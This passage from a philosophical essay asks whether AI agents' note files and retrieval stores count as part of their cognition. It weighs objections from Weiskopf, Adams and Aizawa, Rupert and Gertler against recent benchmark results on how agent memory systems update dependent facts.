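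Claude Sonnet 5 still did better at the end than it had without notes, but all four were doing worse than at their peak. Agents that could keep, delete or summarize raw records mostly kept them, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarize. Agents did equally well with summarizing turned off altogether.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested ACE on AppWorld, with less favorable results than its developers reported. Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of the tasks without memory and 73% with logs of past attempts. With ACE, it completed 76% when the system had the correct solutions and 65% when it did not. GPT-5 mini completed 14% without memory, 23% with the logs, and 10% with ACE, even when the system had the correct solutions. How much an agent gains by reworking its notes evidently depends on which model reworks them.

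### Weiskopf's objection

These experiments mostly concern lessons about how to do a task. An entry that is supposed to work like a belief faces another test, which Daniel Weiskopf set out in *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries* (2008), long before he took part in the exchange about Dotto. He accepts that Otto's notebook meets all four of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, but argues that they leave out a central feature of belief, that a person's beliefs change together.

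His example is Waldo, whose memory fails intermittently. Waldo writes in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and that its café makes a good latte. He later learns that the museum has been torn down, and he remembers this without writing it down. Someone with an ordinary memory would stop believing both sentences, but Waldo's notebook would still contain them. The same thing can happen entirely on paper, if Otto has the address on page 10 and the demolition on page 20. If both entries are beliefs, Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it no longer exists.

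Clark and Chalmers wanted to count the entry as a belief because doing so explains what Otto does. Weiskopf replies that we can't tell what a man with both of those beliefs will do. Attributing beliefs is useful largely because it helps us predict how people will respond to news, and news doesn't change what is written in the notebook. The problem gets worse as the store grows, because the more a person has written down, the less likely he is to remember that an old entry needs changing.

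Weiskopf's standard for integration allows some inconsistency and any method of updating. A notebook could meet it if its owner went through every page after each new entry and corrected whatever the entry affected. He doubts that anyone does this, but an agent that rewrites its own notes might correct them this way.

A defender of the extended mind could say that Otto updates his beliefs when he reads. If he reads both pages before he sets out, he stays at home. But this works only if he finds page 20 and notices what it means for page 10.

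The objection also loses some of its force for a language model. Weiskopf contrasts an inert notebook with a living memory, but a model's parametric memory is fixed during use, which makes it even more inert than Otto's notebook. Researchers can edit a fact in the weights, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* that tests of such edits reveal a gap between recalling the new fact and reasoning about its implications. For a language model, then, a failure to update is no reason to favor information stored inside the network over information stored outside it.

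### A database moves

Suppose a coding agent has four notes about a software project:

1. The main database is at alder.internal.
2. The nightly backup copies alder.internal.
3. The monthly report takes two minutes to run.
4. The database records times in UTC.

The developers have told the agent that the backup always copies the main database and that they timed the report on the machine at alder. One of them now writes, "We've moved the database to birch.internal." The first three notes depended on the old address. The agent should replace the address in the first. It can work out the new content of the second from what the developers said about the backup. It should mark the third as uncertain, because nobody has timed the report on the new machine. It should leave the fourth as it is.

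A search for notes similar to the developer's message would probably return the first. It might well also return the fourth, which mentions the database but needs no change, and miss the third, which shares almost no words with the message. Overwriting the one fact that conflicts with the message leaves the other two unchanged. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* makes this criticism of Zep, which invalidates one link at a time. When a project's deadline changes, Zep does not recheck the meetings and team assignments that depended on it.

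In *MEME*, Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of dependent note. They wrote 100 simulated histories, half of them about software projects, and used invented names so that models could not answer from parametric memory. Some questions, like the one about the backup, had a new answer that followed from a stated rule. For others, like the one about the report, the correct answer was "uncertain". A system earned credit only if it had also answered correctly before the change. Six memory systems, all running on GPT-4.1 mini, averaged 3% on the first kind of question and 1% on the second.

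Most of the systems had stored both the rule and the news. Sometimes the search did not return the news, and sometimes the model gave the old answer even with the news in its prompt. When Jung and colleagues had some of the systems fetch 20 or 40 entries at a time, the prompt contained everything needed to answer in 45% of the failures on changed values and 84% of the failures on uncertain ones. These results count against the reply that updating can wait until the agent reads its notes. A prompt telling the model to find the rule, check whether its source had changed, and then answer raised the scores of an ordinary embedding search to 34% and 41%, but it also gave the model the method that the questions were meant to test.

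The largest improvement came from work done when the notes were written. One of the six systems, MD-flat, keeps everything in a single text file that a model reads and edits through tool calls. The table shows the results on 20 of the histories when Jung and colleagues changed the model that maintains the file.

| Model that maintains the file | Exact recall | History of changes | New value worked out | Uncertainty recognized | Cost per history |
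|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95% | 70% | 0% | 7% | $0.07 |
| GLM-5.1 | 90% | 25% | 13% | 11% | $0.11 |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 15% | 0% | 30% | $0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60% | 20% | 32% | 59% | $4.54 |

Claude Opus 4.7 recorded each fact with a line about what it depended on. When new information changed a fact, it looked for the lines that mentioned that fact and wrote the new values into the file. In the database example, it would have changed the backup note before anyone asked about backups. Using the same model did not help Mem0 or Graphiti, the software underlying Zep, because both break text into small facts and lose the wording about what each fact depends on.

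If success on the two kinds of question were independent, this agent would repair both the second and third notes in about 19% of such cases (0.32 × 0.59). It also did much worse than GPT-4.1 mini at recalling exact wording and listing a fact's earlier values, probably in part because it overwrote old values with new ones. An agent that also keeps its raw records could lose less of this information.

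### Other tests of updating

Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found that researchers have studied how to revise an entry that has changed, but not how to update other entries affected by the change. Several recent benchmarks address this gap. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases in which later news undermines an earlier statement without contradicting it. For example, someone who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 55.2%. When asked directly whether old information still held, it was right 92% of the time if the news concerned the same fact and 69% if it concerned a related one. When the question was phrased as if the old information were still true ("Since the user rides a bike every day ..."), these figures fell to 30% and 14%.

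Chao and colleagues also examined how one memory system, LightMem, handled new information. It retrieved the relevant old entry in 60.5% of cases but judged only 3.3% of those entries to need an update. Their own system, CUPMem, checks old entries whenever new information arrives, including entries about related parts of the user's life. With the same small model, GPT-4o mini, it raised the average score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It was weakest when it had to use the updated information unprompted, for instance in planning a week's commute, where it scored 32% and 43%. Gemini, a much stronger model, scored 71% and 55% on those questions. Correcting an entry therefore does not guarantee that the system will act on the correction. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) instead addresses the problem by checking each draft answer for premises that no longer hold.

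An agent can also revise too much. Wang and colleagues' system, StateGraph, records which notes depend on which. A model decides whether one note depends on another by judging whether the first would still hold if the second were false. The UTC note would still hold, since moving a database does not change how it records times. StateGraph scored 79.5 out of 100 for how accurately it identified the notes that a change had undermined, and 45.6 when Wang and colleagues stopped it from following dependencies beyond the changed entry. When they had it treat every dependent note it reached as outdated, the share of sound notes it rejected rose from 5.2% to 25.0%.

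Mem0 scored 65.1 on the simplest dependencies in this test, far above its 3% in *MEME*. The tests used different models, and identifying an undermined note is easier than also supplying the right answer. Wang and colleagues wrote all 50 cases themselves and did not record how many times they ran each system, so the exact scores warrant some caution. Mem0's score still fell by more than half, to 30.8, when the change had to pass through three or more steps.

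Leaving the old entry in place can also make answers less accurate. *StaleBench* (2026) compares two setups that returned the same top-ranked entry for every question. When the prompt did not show dates, accuracy differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another, apparently because one setup left outdated versions further down the list. Deleting or hiding superseded entries would prevent this if the software can tell which entries are about the same fact.

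### Manipulation or clerical work?

Some of the processing in these systems is clearly clerical. ACE's code adds up the counters and removes entries whose embeddings are too similar. It applies the same rule whatever the entries are about, and it cannot detect when two similar entries are both necessary. If we count the scaffold as part of the subject, the subject is doing this processing itself, but the processing is still clerical.

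Writing a lesson after a task takes more judgment, because the model has to work out why something failed. It also differs from the pupil's arithmetic because her carried 2 is part of working out 34 × 27, whereas an agent that summarizes its notes between tasks is preparing for problems it has not met yet. This seems closer to revising lecture notes before an exam. A plan that an agent corrects several times while tracking down one bug fits Menary's account better, since each version helps determine the next step.

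Claude Opus 4.7's way of maintaining its file is the best candidate for deeper integration among these experiments. It recorded what a fact depended on, as the pupil writes down the digit she will need, and later used that line to work out a new value. This can be done correctly or incorrectly, so there are norms for it. The norms also seem to belong to the model, since GPT-4.1 mini had the same file and tools and hardly ever managed it. Jung and colleagues used software to search for better instructions, and those it selected for GPT-4.1 mini included explicit advice about dependencies, but the scores stayed close to zero.

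Opus followed the practice through to the right value only about a third of the time. A pupil who got long multiplication right that often would still be doing arithmetic, though she would not have mastered it. So by Menary's standard, some rewriting by agents is plausibly the right kind of activity, done unreliably. Weiskopf's standard is harder to meet because it concerns results. He asks that related entries change together in the typical case, and a success rate of one in three falls short of that.

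His objection matters most for entries based on facts that are likely to change. If Maria's sister stays in Leeds, the entry about her needs no rewriting, and the assistant can rely on it as Otto relies on "53rd Street". If she moves to Glasgow, the assistant has to change the city and also reconsider the train it suggested for her birthday.

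## Does any of this show that the store is part of cognition, and not just useful to it?

Most of the experiments so far show that the store interacts causally with a cognitive process (coupling), but the extended mind thesis requires the store to be part of that process (constitution). An assistant could correct the city in Maria's file, reconsider the birthday train and make no mistakes, and still be only a skilled user of the file.

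### From coupling to constitution

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a riddle about why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. Clark's answer, they joke, would be that it was coupled to a mathematician. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that something is part of a cognitive system because it interacts with one. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle. Similarly, a person could always carry a notebook, use it constantly and trust it completely without it becoming part of her memory.

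The objection applies to the constancy, access and endorsement conditions together, because all three describe how a subject interacts with a store. Meeting them perfectly would show that a system is tightly coupled to its store, but not that the store is part of its cognition. Khan and Lipizzi's appeal to speed doesn't answer the objection, because speed is also a feature of how the system interacts with its store.

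Clark agrees that a notebook does not think on its own, but points out that a single neuron doesn't either. He claims that the notebook takes on a cognitive role within the rest of Otto's information processing. This answers the riddle about the pencil and suggests why the muscle example is less decisive than it seems. The nerve cells are not part of the muscle, but they are part of the larger system that moves the arm. Likewise, a retrieval store is clearly not part of the trained network but is part of the product that a company runs. The dispute is over whether the network or the product thinks, if either does.

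Adams and Aizawa argue that a store's connections to an agent can't settle whether it is part of cognition. For that we need a theory of what makes a process cognitive, which they call the mark of the cognitive. Defining a cognitive process as one coupled to a cognitive agent doesn't help, because we would then have to say what makes an agent cognitive. We can skip that question for Otto, since everyone agrees that he thinks, but not for a language model. Clark replied to them in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006). Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017) also defends the extended mind thesis against the charges that it commits a fallacy and lacks a mark of the cognitive.

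### Where the meaning comes from

Adams and Aizawa propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process involving non-derived content. Words, stop signs and fuel gauges have derived content, because they mean what they do by social convention. A thought about a tree has non-derived content, because some natural condition, such as the right causal connection to trees, makes it about trees. Philosophers disagree about what that condition is. On this view, the shapes on a Tetris screen don't even have derived content, because they are the blocks to be rotated, not representations of them.

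The entry "Sister lives in Leeds" has derived content, because its meaning depends on the conventions of English. Embedding vectors and model weights are harder to classify. Training produced these numbers without anyone agreeing that a certain list of them would stand for a museum, and they affect what the software does whether or not anyone knows how to interpret them.

Adams and Aizawa argue that brain states don't get their content by convention. A community can decide that a yellow flag will mean surrender because its members can point to yellow flags, but nobody can pick out the pattern of neurons that carries a particular thought and assign it a meaning. This argument doesn't carry over to a language model, because engineers can read and copy every number in it. But being able to pick out a vector is not enough to give it a meaning. If engineers agreed that the vector for "MoMA, 53rd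 Street" now stood for the Guggenheim, the search would still return the same entries for the same questions unless they also changed the numbers.

One could reply that a model's content is derived in another way, because the model learned from text that people wrote. Adams and Aizawa have answered a similar argument from Clark, who suggested that a mental image of Euler circles (overlapping circles that stand for sets) gets its meaning from convention. They reply that nobody could have such an image if nobody had adopted the convention, just as nobody could picture a car if nobody had invented cars, but that this historical fact doesn't make the image's content conventional. By the same reasoning, learning from human writing doesn't by itself make a model's content derived. But we don't know whether a network trained mostly on text has the right natural connection to museums and sisters.

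If the content of the text, the vectors and the weights is all derived, the objection excludes both the model and its store from cognition, so a critic can't use it to argue that the model thinks and the store merely helps. If the weights have content of their own and the text does not, the content condition separates the network from Maria's file, which suits the critic better. But the keys and values that Klett and Ahle saved outside the network are vectors the model had computed itself, and there is as much reason to credit them with non-derived content as there is for vectors still inside it. The content condition therefore doesn't separate the network from everything stored outside it.

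The requirement that cognitive states have non-derived content may not exclude stored text. Clark imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them later. He thinks we would readily count this as memory, even though the words get their meaning from convention, and that stored items need only connect with states that have content of their own. Adams and Aizawa concede that it is unclear how much of a cognitive state must have non-derived content.

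The remaining demand is for the right kind of causal process. Adams and Aizawa argue that brains process information on different principles from DVD players, phones and cameras. Their evidence is that brains can handle language and recognize faces in varied conditions, while those devices can't. Language models now handle language, so this evidence no longer separates brains from machines in general, although the principles may still differ. The difference between a model and its vector store is even less clear. Vector search multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the products, and so does attention inside the network. In this respect, a vector store is more like the model than Otto's notebook is like his brain. But attention is only one step in a long computation, and most of what the network does has no counterpart in the database.

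The evidence that Adams and Aizawa cite is also about human beings. They say that cognition stays inside the brain as a contingent fact, and in *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition* they call the mere possibility of extension a familiar functionalist idea. A network that works with a database could be an actual case of extended cognition, and facts about human brains don't settle whether it is.

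### The embedded alternative

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defends the view that human thinking is embedded in its surroundings but does not extend into them. Suppose a man wants to speak to his best friend, who is the only other person in the room. He could compare everything he sees with a detailed memory of the friend's face, or he could look for something that moves. The near-empty room makes the friend easier to find, but it is not part of the man's mind.

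Rupert argues that the embedded view explains the same behavior without requiring us to revise our idea of where minds are. He also warns against inferring that the notebook is part of Otto's thinking because an account of that thinking has to mention it. We can't fully understand Nazi Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but the economy was not part of the invasion.

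His other argument is that human memory works in specific ways that notebooks don't. In one kind of experiment, people learn a list of married couples. The experimenters then say that everyone has divorced and remarried, and people learn the new pairs more slowly than they would learn pairs of new names. Psychologists call this negative transfer. People with notebooks would write down the new list. In another experiment, people memorized word pairs such as "cow" and "ball". Those who made up their own sentence linking the words remembered the pairs better than those who read someone else's. With a notebook open during the test, it shouldn't matter who made up the sentence.

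Such effects are a large part of what psychologists of memory try to explain. Rupert thinks a broader category of memory, one that includes any system for storing and retrieving information, would explain very little.

Retrieval stores do show something like negative transfer. A similarity search can return an old version of a fact instead of the new one, as it did with the outdated count of bird species. Rupert can still reply, because he asks why such effects are unavoidable in internal memory but optional in external storage. A developer can remove the effect here by deleting the old entry, but it is much harder to remove a fact from trained weights without affecting others.

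Human memory is arguably the wrong standard for a language model. But the store differs from the model's own parametric memory at least as much as Otto's notebook differs from Inga's memory. For example, a store takes in a fact in one step, while a model usually learns it from many examples. So if fine-grained similarity is required, the store is not the same kind of thing as the model's parametric memory.

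The argument from conservatism is harder to apply to AI. Psychologists treated the human organism as the thinking subject before anyone proposed the extended mind, so keeping that view is the conservative choice. There is no settled practice for language models. Counting Maria's file as part of the subject is a revision if we start from the trained network, but much less of one if we start from the agent that engineers build, with its scaffold and storage. Both descriptions predict the same behavior. "It believes that her sister lives in Leeds" is the shorter way to predict what the assistant will suggest next month, but a developer who wants to know why it booked the wrong city needs the model, the search and the file described separately.

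### How coarse can functionalism be?

Clark appeals to functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief because of its role in a larger system. An entry can play that role even if it doesn't blend and change in storage as biological memories do. Clark adds that psychologists widely thought of the mind as a system of texts and rules for many years, and nobody concluded from this that people couldn't think.

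This reply requires a coarse description of the role. Requiring memory to show negative transfer seems parochial, because Martians who never mixed up old and new information would then have no memories. But the philosopher Mark Sprevak argues that a description coarse enough to include the Martians includes far too much else. Wadham reports in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* that Sprevak takes Clark's argument to imply an extended mind thesis so strong that it is absurd.

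Suppose a Martian is born with an encyclopedia stored in its brain and has never consulted most of it. If the unread articles are already part of its mind, then by parity an unread encyclopedia on a person's shelf seems to be part of that person's mind too. The problem is worse for an agent, which may be able to search most of the public web. Requiring the agent to have created the store doesn't help much. Rupert points out that someone can create an enormous database with a single keystroke without grasping what is in it, and an agent can do the same with a tool call that indexes a million files.

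Sprevak thinks this is a reason to give up functionalism. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* offers a way to keep it, by separating what makes something a psychological state from what makes it a human belief. Human belief may involve relations to consciousness and deliberate judgment, while Martians have their own states, related in different ways. A record in a notebook may not have the right relations to a person's other states to be a human belief, and it has no relations to a Martian's states. Wadham similarly denies that common-sense functionalism implies the extended mind, and says that Clark's argument also needs an optional assumption about what mental kinds are.

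If this is right, we would need to know which states a language model has before we could say whether a stored entry is one of them. Weiskopf's requirement that related entries change together could be part of the answer, but it was meant for human beliefs. Quasi-belief avoids the problem, but its conditions are so easy to meet that a store could hold quasi-beliefs without being part of anything that thinks.

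### When an agent writes "my notes say"

The two-step objection was that Otto believes only that his notebook contains the address. Clark dismisses the extra step as "psychologically unreal".

The two steps that the objection describes are harder to dismiss as unreal when an agent searches its own notes. The agent may write "My notes should have her sister's city", open the file, and then write "My notes say Leeds." The log then contains both steps. The first sentence is in the context window when the model produces the tool call, so it may well be one of the causes of the search.

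The wording alone proves little, because people say "as I remember it, the museum is on 53rd Street" without treating their memory as a reference book. A better test would be to remove the sentence about the notes and see whether the agent still opens the file. If it does so just as often, the sentence was only a comment, and we can leave it out of the explanation as we do with Otto. If it opens the file much less often, the two-step account describes how the system works.

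The objection applies only weakly to injected memory, because the model does nothing to obtain the entry. It applies most strongly to a model that searches notes it wrote, though this arrangement also best fits Chalmers's later wording of the thesis in terms of perception and action. Otto's notebook fits that wording and still avoids the objection, because he looks up the address by perceiving and acting but does so out of habit. An agent would be more like Otto if training made it open the file without first considering what might be in it.

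### Gertler's narrower mind

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, accepts that the entries in Otto's notebook have the same status as the standing beliefs in his brain. She concludes that neither is strictly mental. In her view, only occurrent states, such as the beliefs and sensations a person is having now, strictly belong to the mind.

One of her arguments concerns introspection. Suppose Otto has a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's. They share a notebook, and each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. If the entries are beliefs, Otto and Ingo literally share them, and Ingo can find out what Otto believes the same way Otto does, by reading the notebook. But we usually think people have access to their own minds that nobody else has.

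A defender could say that Otto still has special access to the fact that *he* believes what is on the page, because Ingo would also have to check that the notebook plays the right role in Otto's life. Gertler replies with a case in which someone replaces the notebook for an hour with a copy that says 51st Street. If Otto consults the copy to find out what he believes, he gets the wrong answer. So Otto, like Ingo, has to assume that the notebook in front of him is the one he relies on.

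Shared stores are common in AI systems. Many assistants can read the same handbook, and Maria may be able to read her own file. But a language model's occurrent states are hardly more private, because researchers can read its activations with probes and copy them into another run. If a mind's states must be inaccessible to outsiders even in principle, the objection counts against the whole model, not just the store. Clark rejects this requirement. He argues that if a future technology let you look into his memories, they would still be his.

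Gertler also argues that the notebook is superfluous in explaining what Otto does. It affects where he walks only by causing him to believe, at that moment, that the museum is on 53rd Street. As long as he has that occurrent belief, he walks the same way whatever the notebook says. For a model that gets its information through the prompt, we can state this exactly. Let y be the output of one call, c the contents of the context window and s the contents of the store. With the model and its settings fixed,

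P(y | c, s) = P(y | c)

Once we know what is in the window, knowing what is in the store doesn't help us predict the output of that call. But the same is true inside the network. Once we know the vector that leaves the last layer, knowing the weights of the earlier layers doesn't help us predict the next token. A cause can matter even if its whole effect passes through a later one. Gertler is consistent, since she also excludes the standing beliefs in Inga's brain. If Chalmers is right that a model's dispositional attitudes would be in its weights, her view excludes the weights along with the store, so it doesn't support counting one and not the other.

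Clark and Chalmers object that this view reduces the self to a bundle of passing states. Gertler replies that a common source can unify those states without being one of them, as a factory unifies the cars it makes. For a language model, the source could be the weights alone, or the weights together with Maria's file.

In her other case, an evil demon gives Elsa her beliefs. The demon is always present, and Elsa receives the beliefs without effort and cannot refuse them. The demon seems to meet the same conditions as the notebook, but if Elsa wonders whether a demon controls her, she is wondering about something outside her mind. An always-on retrieval scaffold that supplied entries the model could not reject would resemble the demon more than the notebook.

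### Altering the part and engaging the whole

According to Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, the search for a mark of the cognitive has reached a dead end, and many philosophers now ask which things are constituents of a cognitive process instead. They borrow a test called mutual manipulability from work on mechanisms in science. Something is a component of a mechanism if altering it changes what the mechanism does, and if it changes when the mechanism is engaged in its task. For example, damage to the hippocampus impairs memory, and its activity changes when a person performs a memory task.

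David Kaplan applied the test to extended cognition to separate the real parts of cognition from background causes. Gillett et al. (2022) explain that this separation is necessary to prevent cognitive bloat. *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* reports that Kaplan hoped this would break the stalemate between the two sides.

The table applies the test to four things that affect an agent's answers.

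| Candidate | Does altering it change the answers? | Does engaging the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only index | Yes, if an entry changes | The search runs, but the contents stay the same |
| Notes file | Yes, if a note changes | Yes, the agent edits it as it works |
| Cooling fan in the server | Yes, if it stops and the server shuts down | Yes, it speeds up under a heavy load |
| Maria | Yes, if she asks for something else | Yes, she replies to the agent's questions |

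The notes file easily passes the test. The index passes only if a change in its activity is enough, without a change in its contents. The comparison with the brain suggests that it is enough, since the hippocampus experiment looks for a change in activity and doesn't require the person to form a new memory. The test is then easier to pass than Palermos's requirement of continuous mutual influence, which a read-only corpus fails.

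However, the test is too generous, because the fan and Maria also pass it. We could exclude the fan by requiring specific effects, since changing the note about Leeds changes answers about Leeds, while stopping the fan eventually stops every answer. But Maria's influence is as specific as the note's, and few people would call her a part of her own travel assistant. We could exclude her by defining the task as responding to Maria, but critics could likewise exclude the notes by defining the task as what the model does with the text it receives. We can use the test to identify what takes part in an activity only after we have decided what the activity is. Krickel concludes that we can't determine whether cognition is extended from mutual manipulability alone, and names a "challenge of trivial extendedness" that any such approach faces.

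### Trails in a grid

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) try to make outside memory mathematically precise. They study reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, and define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other observation earlier. In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she sees the folded page, she can be certain she saw it unfolded before.

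They prove that an agent can drop at least one observation from any history that contains an artifact without losing information about what comes next. If H is the history, H′ the shortened version and O the next observation, then

I(O; H) = I(O; H′)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing tells us about another. The theorem requires certainty. It wouldn't cover a saved note that could be mistaken, and many of the notes that Liu and Zhao checked had no adequate support.

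In the experiments, agents had to find a goal in a grid of 13 by 13 locations, each marked by a faint random pattern. The simpler agents had between 16 and 576 weights for each possible move. Those with fewer than 256 weights reached the goal reliably when the shortest path was visible, but could not reach it without a visible path. An agent with 16 weights and a visible path collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues infer from this that the environment supplied memory worth at most 48 weights per move.

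For these agents, though, the number of weights equaled the number of pixels they could see. An agent with 16 weights saw a four-by-four square of pixels, and one with 64 saw an eight-by-eight square. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of memory from the effect of seeing more pixels.

In most of the experiments, the researchers drew the path themselves. In the experiment closest to note-taking, the agent left a trail that gradually faded. Agents with the trail did better at nearly every size, but only the result for 256 weights was statistically significant evidence of outside memory. The agents were not told to leave or follow a trail, and they earned a reward only for reaching the goal. In the slides for a talk with the same title, Martin (2026) includes among the open questions whether such agents can learn to leave useful trails on purpose.

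The slides also justify the measurement by arguing that reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the agent or the environment, so if the agent manages with less, the environment must have supplied the rest. Critics can deny that the amount is fixed, because a visible path may make the problem easier and so reduce the total memory it takes. A driver has less to remember on a well-signposted road than on an unmarked one, but this doesn't show that the signs are part of her memory. The experiments give critics some support, because geometric landmarks also reduced the number of weights needed, even though they recorded nothing the agent had done.

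Martin and colleagues add that the paths meet criteria other philosophers have used for external memory, since they are useful, can change, and affect behavior selectively through learning. Adams and Aizawa would call all of this coupling. The work does offer a way to measure how useful the coupling is, though not whether the store is part of cognition. A developer could compare a small model that has a store with larger models of the same design that don't, to find out how many weights the store replaces.

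### Retreating to extended computation

Smart and colleagues suggested describing Digital Andy as a case of extended computation rather than extended cognition, which avoids most of the objections above. This description doesn't require a mark of the cognitive, a particular grain of functionalism or a view about introspection. Adams and Aizawa could accept it, since they say that even real regularities in information processing across the brain's boundary would not show that the mind extends.

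It doesn't entirely avoid the question of what is a part and what is an input. Let x be Maria's question, s the store, R the search and M the model with its weights θ. The answer is

y = M(θ, x, R(x, s))

We can treat s as an input, like the question, or hold it fixed and treat the store as part of a machine that takes only questions as inputs. The formula allows either, and it allows the same choice for the weights, which the hardware also loads as data. Engineers usually count the weights as part of the machine because they stay the same from one call to the next. There is a similar reason to count a company handbook that the system uses for years, but not a document that a user uploads for one question.

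Claiming only that the system is an extended computation makes the conclusion unremarkable. A payroll program that looks up tax rates in a database on another machine is also an extended computation, and the Otto example isn't needed to show that. This weaker claim also leaves out what made Otto's case interesting. Computation is a process, and Clark and Chalmers said that Otto had his belief before he looked anything up. Between Maria's visits, no search runs and the model processes nothing about her sister. If the assistant believes during that time that her sister lives in Leeds, it does so in the way Otto has a belief about the museum's address while he is asleep, and a theory of computation alone doesn't explain what it is to hold a belief in that way.
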